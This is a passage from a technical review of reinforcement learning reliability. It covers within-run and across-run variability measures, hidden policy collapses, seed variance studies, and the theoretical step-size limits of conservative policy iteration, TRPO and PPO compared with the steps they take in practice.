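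*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of measures that later papers have adopted, including one by Tessler and colleagues and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). Three of the measures apply within a run and are calculated from the agent's test returns $R_1, R_2, \dots$ at regular points during training.

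The first is *dispersion across time*. A good run has rising returns, and a measure of variability shouldn't penalise it for that. Chan and colleagues therefore remove the trend by taking the change from each evaluation to the next, $R_t - R_{t-1}$. They then compute the interquartile range of these changes (the 75th percentile minus the 25th) within a sliding window along the run. A run that improves by the same amount at every evaluation has a dispersion of zero.

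The interquartile range ignores the most extreme quarter of the values at each end, so it can miss a rare collapse. The other two measures look only at the bad tail. They use the *conditional value at risk*, which comes from finance:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big],$$

where $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of $X$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the average of the worst 10% of values. *Short-term risk* applies it to the changes between evaluations. *Long-term risk* applies it to the *drawdown*, the distance below the best return so far:

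$$\text{Drawdown}_T = R_T - \max_{t \le T} R_t .$$

Three invented Hopper runs with ten evaluations each show how the measures differ, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a single window:

| Invented run | Test returns | Interquartile range of changes | CVaR of changes | CVaR of drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | alternate between 3,500 and 3,450 | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| One collapse | the same, except for 600 at the sixth evaluation | 100 | −2,900 | −2,900 |
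| Slow decline | fall by 250 each time, from 3,500 to 1,250 | 0 | −250 | −2,250 |

The collapse doesn't affect the interquartile range, and the run that loses almost two thirds of its performance has the best score on that measure. A paper that reports only dispersion across time could therefore miss the failures that conservative updates are supposed to prevent.

Chan and colleagues define similar measures across runs. They smooth each learning curve to filter out short-lived fluctuations within runs, then take the interquartile range of the returns across runs at the same point in training. They measure risk across runs as the CVaR of the final returns. Their last two measures cover the variation between episodes of one fixed, trained policy.

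The user still has to make some choices, such as the length of the window. Long-term risk also depends on how often the agent is evaluated, so comparisons need the same evaluation schedule. To compare algorithms that reach different returns, Chan and colleagues divide the measures by the range of performance. Across tasks, they average the algorithms' ranks. An average rank shows which algorithm is more reliable, but not by how much.

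"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" applies its reliability measures to DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and REINFORCE on MuJoCo tasks, and finds that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

### How averaging hides TD3's collapses

Tessler and colleagues plotted the individual TD3 runs on Hopper and InvertedPendulum without smoothing. The agents found policies that scored about 3,500 on Hopper and the maximum of 1,000 on InvertedPendulum, but didn't keep them. A near-optimal policy could become very bad by the next evaluation.

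Tessler and colleagues evaluated each run every 1,000 training steps, averaging over 100 episodes each time. A few unlucky starts can't cause a large drop in an average of that many episodes, so a large drop means the policy itself must have become worse.

These collapses are easy to miss in learning curves because researchers often plot a moving average over the last several evaluations. Suppose an InvertedPendulum run drops from 1,000 to 100 at one evaluation and then recovers. A moving average over ten evaluations falls only to 910. If the figure also averages five runs and the other four stay at 1,000, the curve dips to 982, which looks like noise. Tables that report each run's best score hide collapses completely, because later evaluations can't lower that score. The 2018 TD3 results in the table of MuJoCo tasks above are best scores.

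In simulation, users can often work around collapses by saving the policy regularly and keeping the best copy. But as Chan and colleagues point out, an unstable algorithm needs more frequent evaluations to catch its peak, and these can require a lot of resources. The best measured score is also partly luck. If 100 saved policies all have a true average return of 3,000, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 100, the highest of the 100 measurements will be about 3,250 on average. If the agent learns on a real robot, a collapse does its damage before anyone can restore the saved copy.

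### Early studies of variation between runs

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested DDPG and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They tuned the settings for Hopper and HalfCheetah, then ran the best configuration ten times with different seeds. They randomly divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group.

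For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two averages looked like results from two different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over all of training, gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. On Hopper the difference was not significant ($p = 0.18$). DDPG's averages also differed between the groups, and even the tuned settings didn't give stable results on either task.

Both groups came from the same configuration, so the "significant" difference on HalfCheetah is a false positive. The p-value deserves little weight. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so a test that just ranked this division among the alternatives could not give a p-value below 0.008. The reported value is smaller, but it depends on the t-test's assumptions about how returns are distributed. Whatever the exact p-value, an average of five runs, which was common at the time, can make an algorithm look much better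 or worse than it is.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made the problem widely known. It presents the same TRPO experiment with the same test statistic, so the two papers don't provide two independent findings. Its other experiments cover more algorithms and more sources of variation, with five runs each.

Returns varied with the implementation and the size of the network. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network sizes and activation functions had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah after two million steps. PPO's average return on Hopper was 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Both effects make published results hard to reproduce, but they are separate from the variation between runs with identical code and settings.

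That variation was large too, especially for DDPG. DDPG's mean return on Hopper was 1,632, with a 95% confidence interval from 607 to 2,370. On Walker2d, another method, ACKTR, averaged 44% more than DDPG, but the interval for this difference ran from −81% to +112%, so five runs per algorithm weren't enough to tell which was better.

Henderson and colleagues also found papers that reported only their best few runs. They recommended doing many runs with different seeds, testing for significance, and disclosing all code and settings. They didn't specify a fixed number of runs, because the number needed depends on how much the algorithm's results vary.

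Scores also vary between episodes played by the same trained agent. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with ten seeds for each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then tested each agent for 100 episodes. In some cases all ten agents had about the same wide distribution of scores, so a researcher who tested each agent for only a few episodes could have mistaken variation between episodes for variation between seeds. On Space Invaders, by contrast, the scores had two peaks only when pooled across agents. To separate the two kinds of variation, an experiment needs several seeds and many test episodes per seed.

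### How much of the variation is fixable?

The early studies documented the variation but explained little of it. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, looked for its causes in an algorithm derived from DDPG that controls simulated robots from camera images. They trained 40 agents on each of the five tasks with the highest relative variance in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000.

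In training a two-legged figure to walk, most runs did well, but several failed early and never recovered. The mean score was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. If 80% of runs scored 950 and 20% scored 50, the mean would be 770 and the standard deviation 360, so a minority of failures can account for nearly all the variation.

Bjorck and colleagues then ruled out several explanations:

- **Unlucky starts.** They trained pairs of agents with the same initial network weights and the same initial experience, but with different random numbers afterwards. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated.
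- **Unforgiving tasks.** When they replaced some of a good policy's actions with random ones, performance declined gradually.
- **Poor image processing.** Agents that started with the trained image-processing layers of a successful run varied almost as much as before.

In the failed runs, the actions also stayed close to the limits of −1 and 1 throughout training. The actor computes a number $x$ for each joint and passes it through the function $\tanh(x)$, which squeezes it into that range. The slope of this function is $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, which is 1 at $x = 0$ but only about 0.0002 at $x = 5$. The actor's gradient contains this slope as a factor, so when $x$ becomes large the gradient almost vanishes and the actor stops learning. Most runs started in this condition, and the successful ones escaped from it.

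One simple remedy was to rescale the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length, which makes it harder for $x$ to grow. Doing this in both the actor and the critic reduced the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 7 and raised the mean from 769 to 962. Combined with a penalty on large $x$ and some extra training of the image-processing layers, it reduced the average standard deviation on the five tasks from 181 to 82 and raised the average score from 405 to 594, again with 40 runs per task.

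After two further changes, the average standard deviation across 21 tasks was less than a third of its original value. Much of the remaining variation came from tasks where rewards are rare. Performance got worse on two tasks, at least without new tuning.

Removing a flaw in this agent's design reduced the variation without lowering the average return, which is good evidence that the flaw caused much of the variation. The same flaw may not cause most of the variation in other agents, since Bjorck and colleagues studied only one and expect the effective remedies to depend on the algorithm.

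### Why a confidence interval doesn't measure spread

Many papers report a mean with a confidence interval, which describes how precisely the experiment has determined the mean. With enough runs, the interval can be narrow even when the runs differ widely, so readers may be misled if they take a narrow interval as a sign that the runs were similar.

Suppose half of an algorithm's runs end at 500 and the other half at 3,500. The mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 1,500. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 150 for 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is then about 1,700 to 2,300, a range that contains none of the runs. With 10,000 runs the interval would be ten times narrower, but the next run would still be equally likely to end at 500 or 3,500.

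Clary and colleagues found a real case of this. One algorithm's mean score on the Atari game Breakout was 209.3, with a standard error of only 3.2, although individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro, 2021) persuaded much of the field to report intervals. Papers had been comparing mean or median scores across many tasks after only a few runs per task, ignoring how uncertain those scores were. Intervals are the right tool for deciding whether one algorithm really performs better overall than another.

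Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores, because a few extreme runs affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. This is a drawback for assessing reproducibility, because if 20% of the runs on a task fail, the interquartile mean for that task discards all of them. Agarwal and colleagues' *performance profiles* include the failed runs, because they show what share of all runs exceeds each possible score.

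### One hundred runs per task

Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread directly, using the 100 runs of PPO and SAC on each of 59 control tasks mentioned earlier. They define a run's performance as its average return over all training episodes, so both slow learning and a poor final policy lower it.

Their measure is the distance between the 5th and the 95th percentile of the runs, as a percentage of the range of possible returns:

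$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%,$$

where $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$-th percentile of performance, and $M$ and $m$ are the maximum and minimum returns on the task. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns lie between 0 and 1,000, an IPR-90 of 30% means that the near-best and near-worst runs are 300 points apart. The MuJoCo tasks have no such simple limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood use the highest and lowest returns they observed.

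They prefer percentiles to the standard deviation because performance across runs usually isn't normally distributed. A statistical test found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of the cases. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around 0. These runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the usual figure wouldn't show them. Whether the episode returns of one fixed policy are normally distributed is a separate question, which matters for acceptance tests.

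For a broader comparison they added TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. On the 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, again with 100 runs each, they found:

| Algorithm | Training steps | IPR-90, whole run | IPR-90, last 100,000 steps | Tasks where even the 95th-percentile run scored below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 26 of 48 |
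| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 19 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 17 of 48 |

The two IPR-90 columns are averages over the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms had a 95th percentile of at least 200. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other tasks because runs that all fail have similar results, which would make a failing algorithm look reproducible. For comparison, when they repeatedly trained ordinary image-recognition networks, the largest spread was 5%. Even TD-MPC's spread is more than twice as large.

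The table compares the algorithms as people typically run them, with training budgets that differ by a factor of up to 20, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. It also contains no results for DDPG or TD3. The results concern reproducibility and reveal little about stability, because performance is averaged over the whole run and a brief collapse barely changes the average.

PPO's reputation for stability mostly concerns the course of a single run. PPO can improve steadily within each run and still end up at different levels in different runs, so its position in the table is consistent with that reputation.

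Better performance doesn't necessarily bring better reproducibility either. Tanaka and Mahmood compared the deep Q-network with Rainbow, an improved version of it, on five Atari games. Rainbow's median score was more than twice as high, and its near-worst runs beat the deep Q-network's near-best ones, but the IPR-90 fell only from 17.4% to 14.3%.

Tanaka and Mahmood also tested layer normalisation and the rescaling of the second-to-last layer that Bjorck and colleagues had recommended. For PPO, these narrowed the spread or raised performance, especially when combined. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. The SAC result limits how far Bjorck and colleagues' finding generalises, though Tanaka and Mahmood kept the original algorithms' settings, and retuning might change the result.

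The main drawback of IPR-90 is that it needs many runs. If 5% of an algorithm's runs fail, ten runs will include no failures about 60% of the time. Even if 30% fail, five runs will include no failures 17% of the time. With so few runs, no statistic can reliably describe the worst cases, and plotting every run is the most informative option. When there are many runs, Tanaka and Mahmood suggest plotting them all faintly and highlighting the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Plotting an average curve instead can show gradual progress that no individual run made.

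### Training agents to behave alike

Hussing and colleagues try to make independent runs produce similar policies. They measure the difference between two policies with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. For each algorithm, they average the divergence over all pairs of runs and over the states that the trained policies visit.

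Their method builds on SAC's reward for random actions. A weight $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the strength of this reward. With a finite number of actions, the ideal policy for given action values is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(Q(s,b)/\alpha\big)} .$$

The policy almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value when the temperature is low, and it chooses nearly at random when the temperature is high.

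Suppose the critic in one run estimates the values of two actions at 102 and 100, and the critic in another run estimates them at 100 and 102. At a temperature of 0.5, the first agent takes the first action 98% of the time and the second agent takes it 2% of the time, and the KL divergence between their policies is 3.9. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 62% and 38% and the divergence is only 0.12, even though the critics disagree as much as before.

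The central theorem generalises this example. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the largest difference between the two critics' estimates for any action in state $s$. If both runs use the same temperature and it is at least $\Delta(s)/\kappa$, for some chosen constant $\kappa$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(1)}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{(2)}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le 2\kappa .$$

To prove it, fix a state and let $p_i(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in run $i$, $q_i(a)$ its estimated value, and $Z_i$ the sum in the denominator of the policy formula. Then

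$$\ln\frac{p_1(a)}{p_2(a)} = \frac{q_1(a) - q_2(a)}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{Z_2}{Z_1} .$$

The first term is at most $\Delta(s)/\alpha$, which is at most $\kappa$. Each term of one sum is at most $e^{\Delta(s)/\alpha}$ times the corresponding term of the other, so the second term is also at most $\kappa$. The KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is at most $2\kappa$.

A constant high temperature would also satisfy the theorem, but the agents would never stop acting at random. Hussing and colleagues therefore let the temperature fall as the critics come to agree. A second theorem covers two runs of value iteration that share this temperature and update all values exactly. Their disagreement shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ in every sweep, and their values end up close to optimal. The remaining error comes from the minimum temperature.

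In practice, a run has no access to another run's critic, so QED (Q-value expectile disagreement) substitutes the disagreement between the two critics that SAC, like TD3, already trains. It samples eight actions from the current policy and computes a value near the top of the range of disagreements. It divides this value by the number of action dimensions and by a constant $k$, then uses the result to set the temperature, so a smaller $k$ means more randomness. The temperature never drops below the one SAC would choose on its own.

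Disagreement between the two critics in one run is a plausible but imperfect substitute for disagreement across runs. Across tasks, the early disagreement between the two critics explained 77% of the variation in how much the critics of separate runs disagreed. But the two critics in one run learn from the same data, so they may share errors that a critic in another run wouldn't make. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about QED itself, both because of this substitution and because QED uses continuous actions and neural networks in place of the ideal policy.

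Hussing and colleagues tested QED on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs of two million steps each. They added it to SAC with layer normalisation, and to MAD-SAC, a variant that also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the environment. In both cases the divergence between runs fell by a factor of about 100, and with a suitable $k$ the returns stayed about the same. More randomness can lower the KL divergence without making the agents' typical actions more alike, so they also compared the actions that the MAD-SAC agents took over 100 steps. With QED these actions were much more similar too, and on the cheetah task all the agents set off with the same wide jump.

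Returns did not always become more similar when behaviour did. The variation in returns fell by up to 50% for MAD-SAC, but it didn't fall for SAC, because some runs became unstable and failed. The 50% figure is the reduction in the width of a confidence interval for the interquartile mean. Since the number of runs was the same throughout, a narrower interval suggests less variation between runs. But the interquartile mean gives little weight to the worst runs, so it is a poor measure of rare failures.

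SAC's failures probably have to do with the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. In a small example, Hussing and colleagues gave an agent data from only part of the range of possible actions. At a temperature of 0.1, it learned a good policy even though its critic overestimated actions outside the data. At 0.15, it sampled those actions more often, the errors grew, and the policy collapsed. Extra randomness can therefore make runs more alike but also cause the kind of collapse described in the previous section.

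The method also slows learning, because the agent keeps exploring until its critics agree. At the lowest divergence, MAD-SAC lost about 5% of its return and SAC more than 10%. A fixed high temperature gave a mean return about 7% lower than MAD-SAC with QED at the same divergence. The trade-off was worse on tasks with many action dimensions, where the divergence often stayed above 1, the level that Hussing and colleagues consider important for similar behaviour over many steps.

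## Keeping the new policy close to the old one

Exact policy iteration can safely replace the whole policy at once because its values are correct in every state. When the values are only approximate, replacing the whole policy can make it much worse. The oldest remedy is to change only a small part of the policy at a time. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) calculated how large a change is safe. TRPO and PPO were developed from that calculation, but they take much larger steps than it allows.

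### The performance difference lemma

The *advantage* of an action, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$, is the gain from taking that action once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Kakade and Langford's *performance difference lemma* expresses the difference in performance between any two policies in terms of advantages. The formula given earlier, which Sandhu and Parr start from, is one form of this lemma.

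To derive the lemma, let a new policy $\pi'$ control the robot, and score each of its actions by the advantage under the old policy $\pi$. The advantage at step $t$ is, on average, $r_t + \gamma v^\pi(s_{t+1}) - v^\pi(s_t)$. Discounting these scores and adding them up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \big(\gamma^{t+1} v^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t v^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

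The first term on the right is $J(\pi')$, the expected discounted return of the new policy. In the second term, every value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except for $-v^\pi(s_0)$, which averages to $-J(\pi)$. Hence

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is again the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state.

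The agent can't sample the new policy's states in advance. It can average the advantage over the old policy's states instead, but this estimate can be positive even when the new policy lowers the return. Suppose a new Hopper policy leans further forward. Its actions have an advantage of 0.1 in ordinary strides and −1 in nearly fallen poses, which the old policy reaches 1% of the time. The average over the old data is 0.089, for a predicted gain of 8.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If leaning forward brings the robot into those poses 20% of the time, the true average is −0.12 and the return falls by 12.

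Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". The shortcut works if both policies visit similar states, and *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that they will if the policies are similar.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find a roughly greedy policy $\pi^+$, one that mostly chooses actions with large advantages over the current policy $\pi$.
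2. Run fresh episodes to estimate $\mathbb{A}$, the average advantage of $\pi^+$ over the states that $\pi$ visits.
3. Stop if the estimate is too small to rule out that $\pi^+$ is no better.
4. Otherwise, mix the two policies: $\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi^+$.

The mixture is random. At every step the agent follows $\pi^+$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise.

The rate $\alpha$ comes from a lower bound on the improvement. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi^+$ has in any single state. Then

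$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to the mixture. The old policy's actions have an average advantage of zero, so in every state the mixture has $\alpha$ times the advantage of $\pi^+$. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, the agent hasn't followed $\pi^+$ before step $t$, so its state has the same distribution as under the old policy and the estimate $\mathbb{A}$ applies. Otherwise the agent could be in any state, and the proof allows for the worst possible error, $2\epsilon$. This error only affects performance if the agent follows $\pi^+$ at least twice, once before step $t$ and again at step $t$. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the gain is proportional to $\alpha$, so a small enough $\alpha$ always improves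 the policy if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive.

$\alpha$ must be very small when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, events 100 steps ahead still matter, so the agent should seldom leave the old policy's path within 100 steps. It almost certainly leaves within that time if $\alpha = 0.1$, but has a 78% chance of staying on the path for all 100 steps if $\alpha = 0.0025$.

Maximising a slightly weaker form of the bound gives a rate of $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4\epsilon)$ and a guaranteed gain of $\mathbb{A}^2/(8\epsilon)$. Since $\mathbb{A}$ can't exceed $\epsilon$, this rate is never above $(1-\gamma)/4$, or 0.0025 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In a more ordinary case, with $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the rate is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. If values lie between 0 and 100, the agent would need 800 such updates to guarantee a gain of one point.

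With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update in the run improves the policy. The $\delta$ covers the whole run because the proof divides it among all the updates. The policy $\pi^+$ only has to be good on average, which is a much weaker requirement than the worst-case accuracy in the bounds for approximate policy iteration. An inaccurate critic can propose a bad $\pi^+$, but the fresh episodes in step 2 should expose it.

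This protection requires many episodes. For a task with two possible actions, an error level of 5% for the run, and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible value, Kakade and Langford's inequalities require about 360,000 episodes before each update, and the run could take up to 7,200 updates. The algorithm also has to start episodes in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. The guarantee is for performance from those starting states, so performance from the task's normal starting states can still fall at some updates.

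### TRPO

The mixture is awkward for neural networks, because the agent has to store every greedy policy it has ever mixed in. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of stochastic policies. They measure the change in a state by the *total variation distance*, $D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_a |\pi'(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)|$, which is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. With $\alpha$ now standing for the largest such change in any state, and $\epsilon$ for the largest advantage of any action, positive or negative,

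$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

$L_\pi$ is the shortcut from before, which estimates the new policy's return using the states the old policy visits. The proof is also similar. If two policies differ by at most $\alpha$ in every state, one can couple their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and errors in the estimate arise only after they first pick different actions.

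The squared total variation distance is never more than the KL divergence, so the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence in place of $\alpha^2$. If each update maximises the right-hand side, the return can't fall, because the right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$ when $\pi' = \pi$ and so its maximum is at least $J(\pi)$. This procedure requires exact advantages, but the new policy doesn't have to be a mixture.

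With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty coefficient is $4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 = 39{,}600$, so a total variation change of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values span only 100, which makes the bound useless for such a step. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the worst action to the best raises the average advantage by at most $2\alpha\epsilon$, which predicts a gain of at most $200\alpha$, or 20 for this step. The gain exceeds the penalty only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.005, and the difference is largest at about 0.0025. This limit is the same as for conservative policy iteration and doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ multiplies both the gain and the penalty.

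Schulman and colleagues knew that these steps were too small to be practical. TRPO therefore gives up the penalty and solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\; L_\pi(\pi') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s))\big] \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is now a limit on the change in the policy, not an error level. They set it to 0.01 in all their robot experiments. Even if the KL divergence were no more than 0.01 in any state, the penalty would still be 396 in the example above.

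The constraint also replaces the largest divergence with the average, because enforcing a limit in every state is impractical. This loses much of the proof. If the KL divergence is 1 in 1% of the old policy's states and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.01. If the new policy visits those states more often, as the Hopper did in the example, the average over the old policy's states won't reflect the increase. The algorithm also estimates the advantages and the constraint from samples, while the theorem assumes exact advantages.

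Later work recovered a guarantee for the average constraint, though a weaker one. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) limit how much the return can fall in one update. With $\epsilon'$ for the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

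Choosing $\delta$ therefore limits the worst-case loss, but for $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon' = 1$ the permitted loss is 1,400. To limit it to 10, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0000005.

In practice, TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in the MuJoCo simulator, with results averaged over five runs. The natural policy gradient, an earlier method that fixes the penalty coefficient instead of the size of the change, didn't learn to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the stricter limit on the largest divergence only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. Learning was somewhat slower than with the limit on average divergence, but otherwise much the same. This is some evidence for the approximation on an easy task, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

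### PPO

TRPO's constrained optimisation is complicated and costly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with an objective that ordinary gradient steps can maximise. Let $\rho_t = \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of an action that the agent took, and $\hat A_t$ the estimated advantage of that action. PPO maximises the average of

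$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

usually with $c = 0.2$. Suppose a good action had a probability of 0.5. The objective rises as the probability grows to 0.6 and is flat after that, so there is nothing to gain from a further increase. For a bad action, it is flat below 0.4. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, for example by making a bad action much more likely. In that case the objective isn't flat, and the gradient pushes the probability back.

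PPO has no improvement bound of its own, and clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay within its limit. All the ratios start at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. If that step is large, it can move a ratio outside the range. The gradient for that action is then zero, so it doesn't bring the ratio back, and updates for other states can still change the ratio through the shared network weights. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit while PPO trained a simulated humanoid, although the average KL divergence stayed moderate.

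Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the policy could still change far more than the theory supports. The total variation change could reach 0.1, and a step of that size has a penalty of 396.

### How far the steps exceed the limit

Sandhu and Parr also arrive at a limit of about 0.0025 for the worst-case total variation change at $\gamma = 0.99$. They compare this with the average KL divergence of around 0.05 that Engstrom and colleagues measured for TRPO and PPO, and conclude that these updates are at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement.

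The factor of 20 comes from dividing a KL divergence by a total variation distance, which are different measures. One can be converted to the other for the policies that TRPO and PPO typically use on MuJoCo, which draw each torque from a normal distribution. If an update shifts the mean of that distribution but not its spread, a KL divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.126, or 50 times the limit. The table applies the same conversion to TRPO's original setting.

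| Update | Size of the change | Total variation | Multiple of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's original limit | average KL of 0.01 | about 0.056 | 23 |
| PPO, if clipping worked perfectly | ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 | up to 0.1 | up to 40 |
| TRPO and PPO, as cited by Sandhu and Parr | average KL of about 0.05 | about 0.126 | 50 |
| Muesli, a later algorithm that Sandhu and Parr also cite | total variation of up to 0.46 | up to 0.46 | up to 184 |

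"At least 20 times" is a cautious figure. The true multiples could be higher, because the limit applies to the state with the largest change and the KL figures are averages. The gap is also much wider in KL divergence. A total variation distance of 0.0025 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 0.00002, so 0.05 is about 2,500 times too large.

A step beyond the limit may be harmless, because the bound covers the worst task and the worst arrangement of advantages. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state task attains their version exactly, but the bound is presumably much looser on most tasks. Still, an agent that takes steps this large can't rely on the theorem for protection.

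### Conservative policy iteration with neural networks

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019), in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, went back to the original mixture and built it into the deep Q-network. Their agent has a critic and a policy network, each with a slow copy, and learns from a replay buffer. Instead of storing all the old greedy policies, they train the policy network to imitate the mixture

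$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi^- + \alpha\,\pi^+,$$

where $\pi^-$ is the slow copy of the policy and $\pi^+$ takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Little of the original proof still applies, because the critic learns from one-step bootstrapped targets and old data, and the network only approximates the mixture. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold. They do show that the scheme converges to the optimal values if there are no errors, with each iteration multiplying the gap to the optimal values by about $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$. Caution isn't needed when the critic is perfect, and it slows convergence. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, halving the gap takes about 69,000 iterations, against 69 for ordinary value iteration.

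To avoid paying it throughout training, they let the rate adapt:

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_0\,\frac{\text{average estimated advantage of } \pi^+}{\text{largest estimated value}} .$$

The agent takes larger steps when the greedy policy's expected improvement is large and smaller steps as it shrinks. The rate's numerator is a moving average and its denominator is a slowly decaying maximum, so a single batch can't change the rate much. A second version divides by the largest estimated advantage in any state. Vieillard and colleagues adapted this version from *safe policy iteration*, a refinement of Kakade and Langford's method with a sharper bound.

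The first formula has the same form as Kakade and Langford's rate but differs in scale. Vieillard and colleagues treat $\alpha_0$ as a replacement for the constant 1/4 in the theory, but Kakade and Langford multiply all their values by $1-\gamma$, and Vieillard and colleagues don't. After conversion, the proof supports a constant of $(1-\gamma)/4$, or 0.0025 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Vieillard and colleagues use. They set $\alpha_0$ to 0.1 with this formula on Cartpole, which is 40 times as large.

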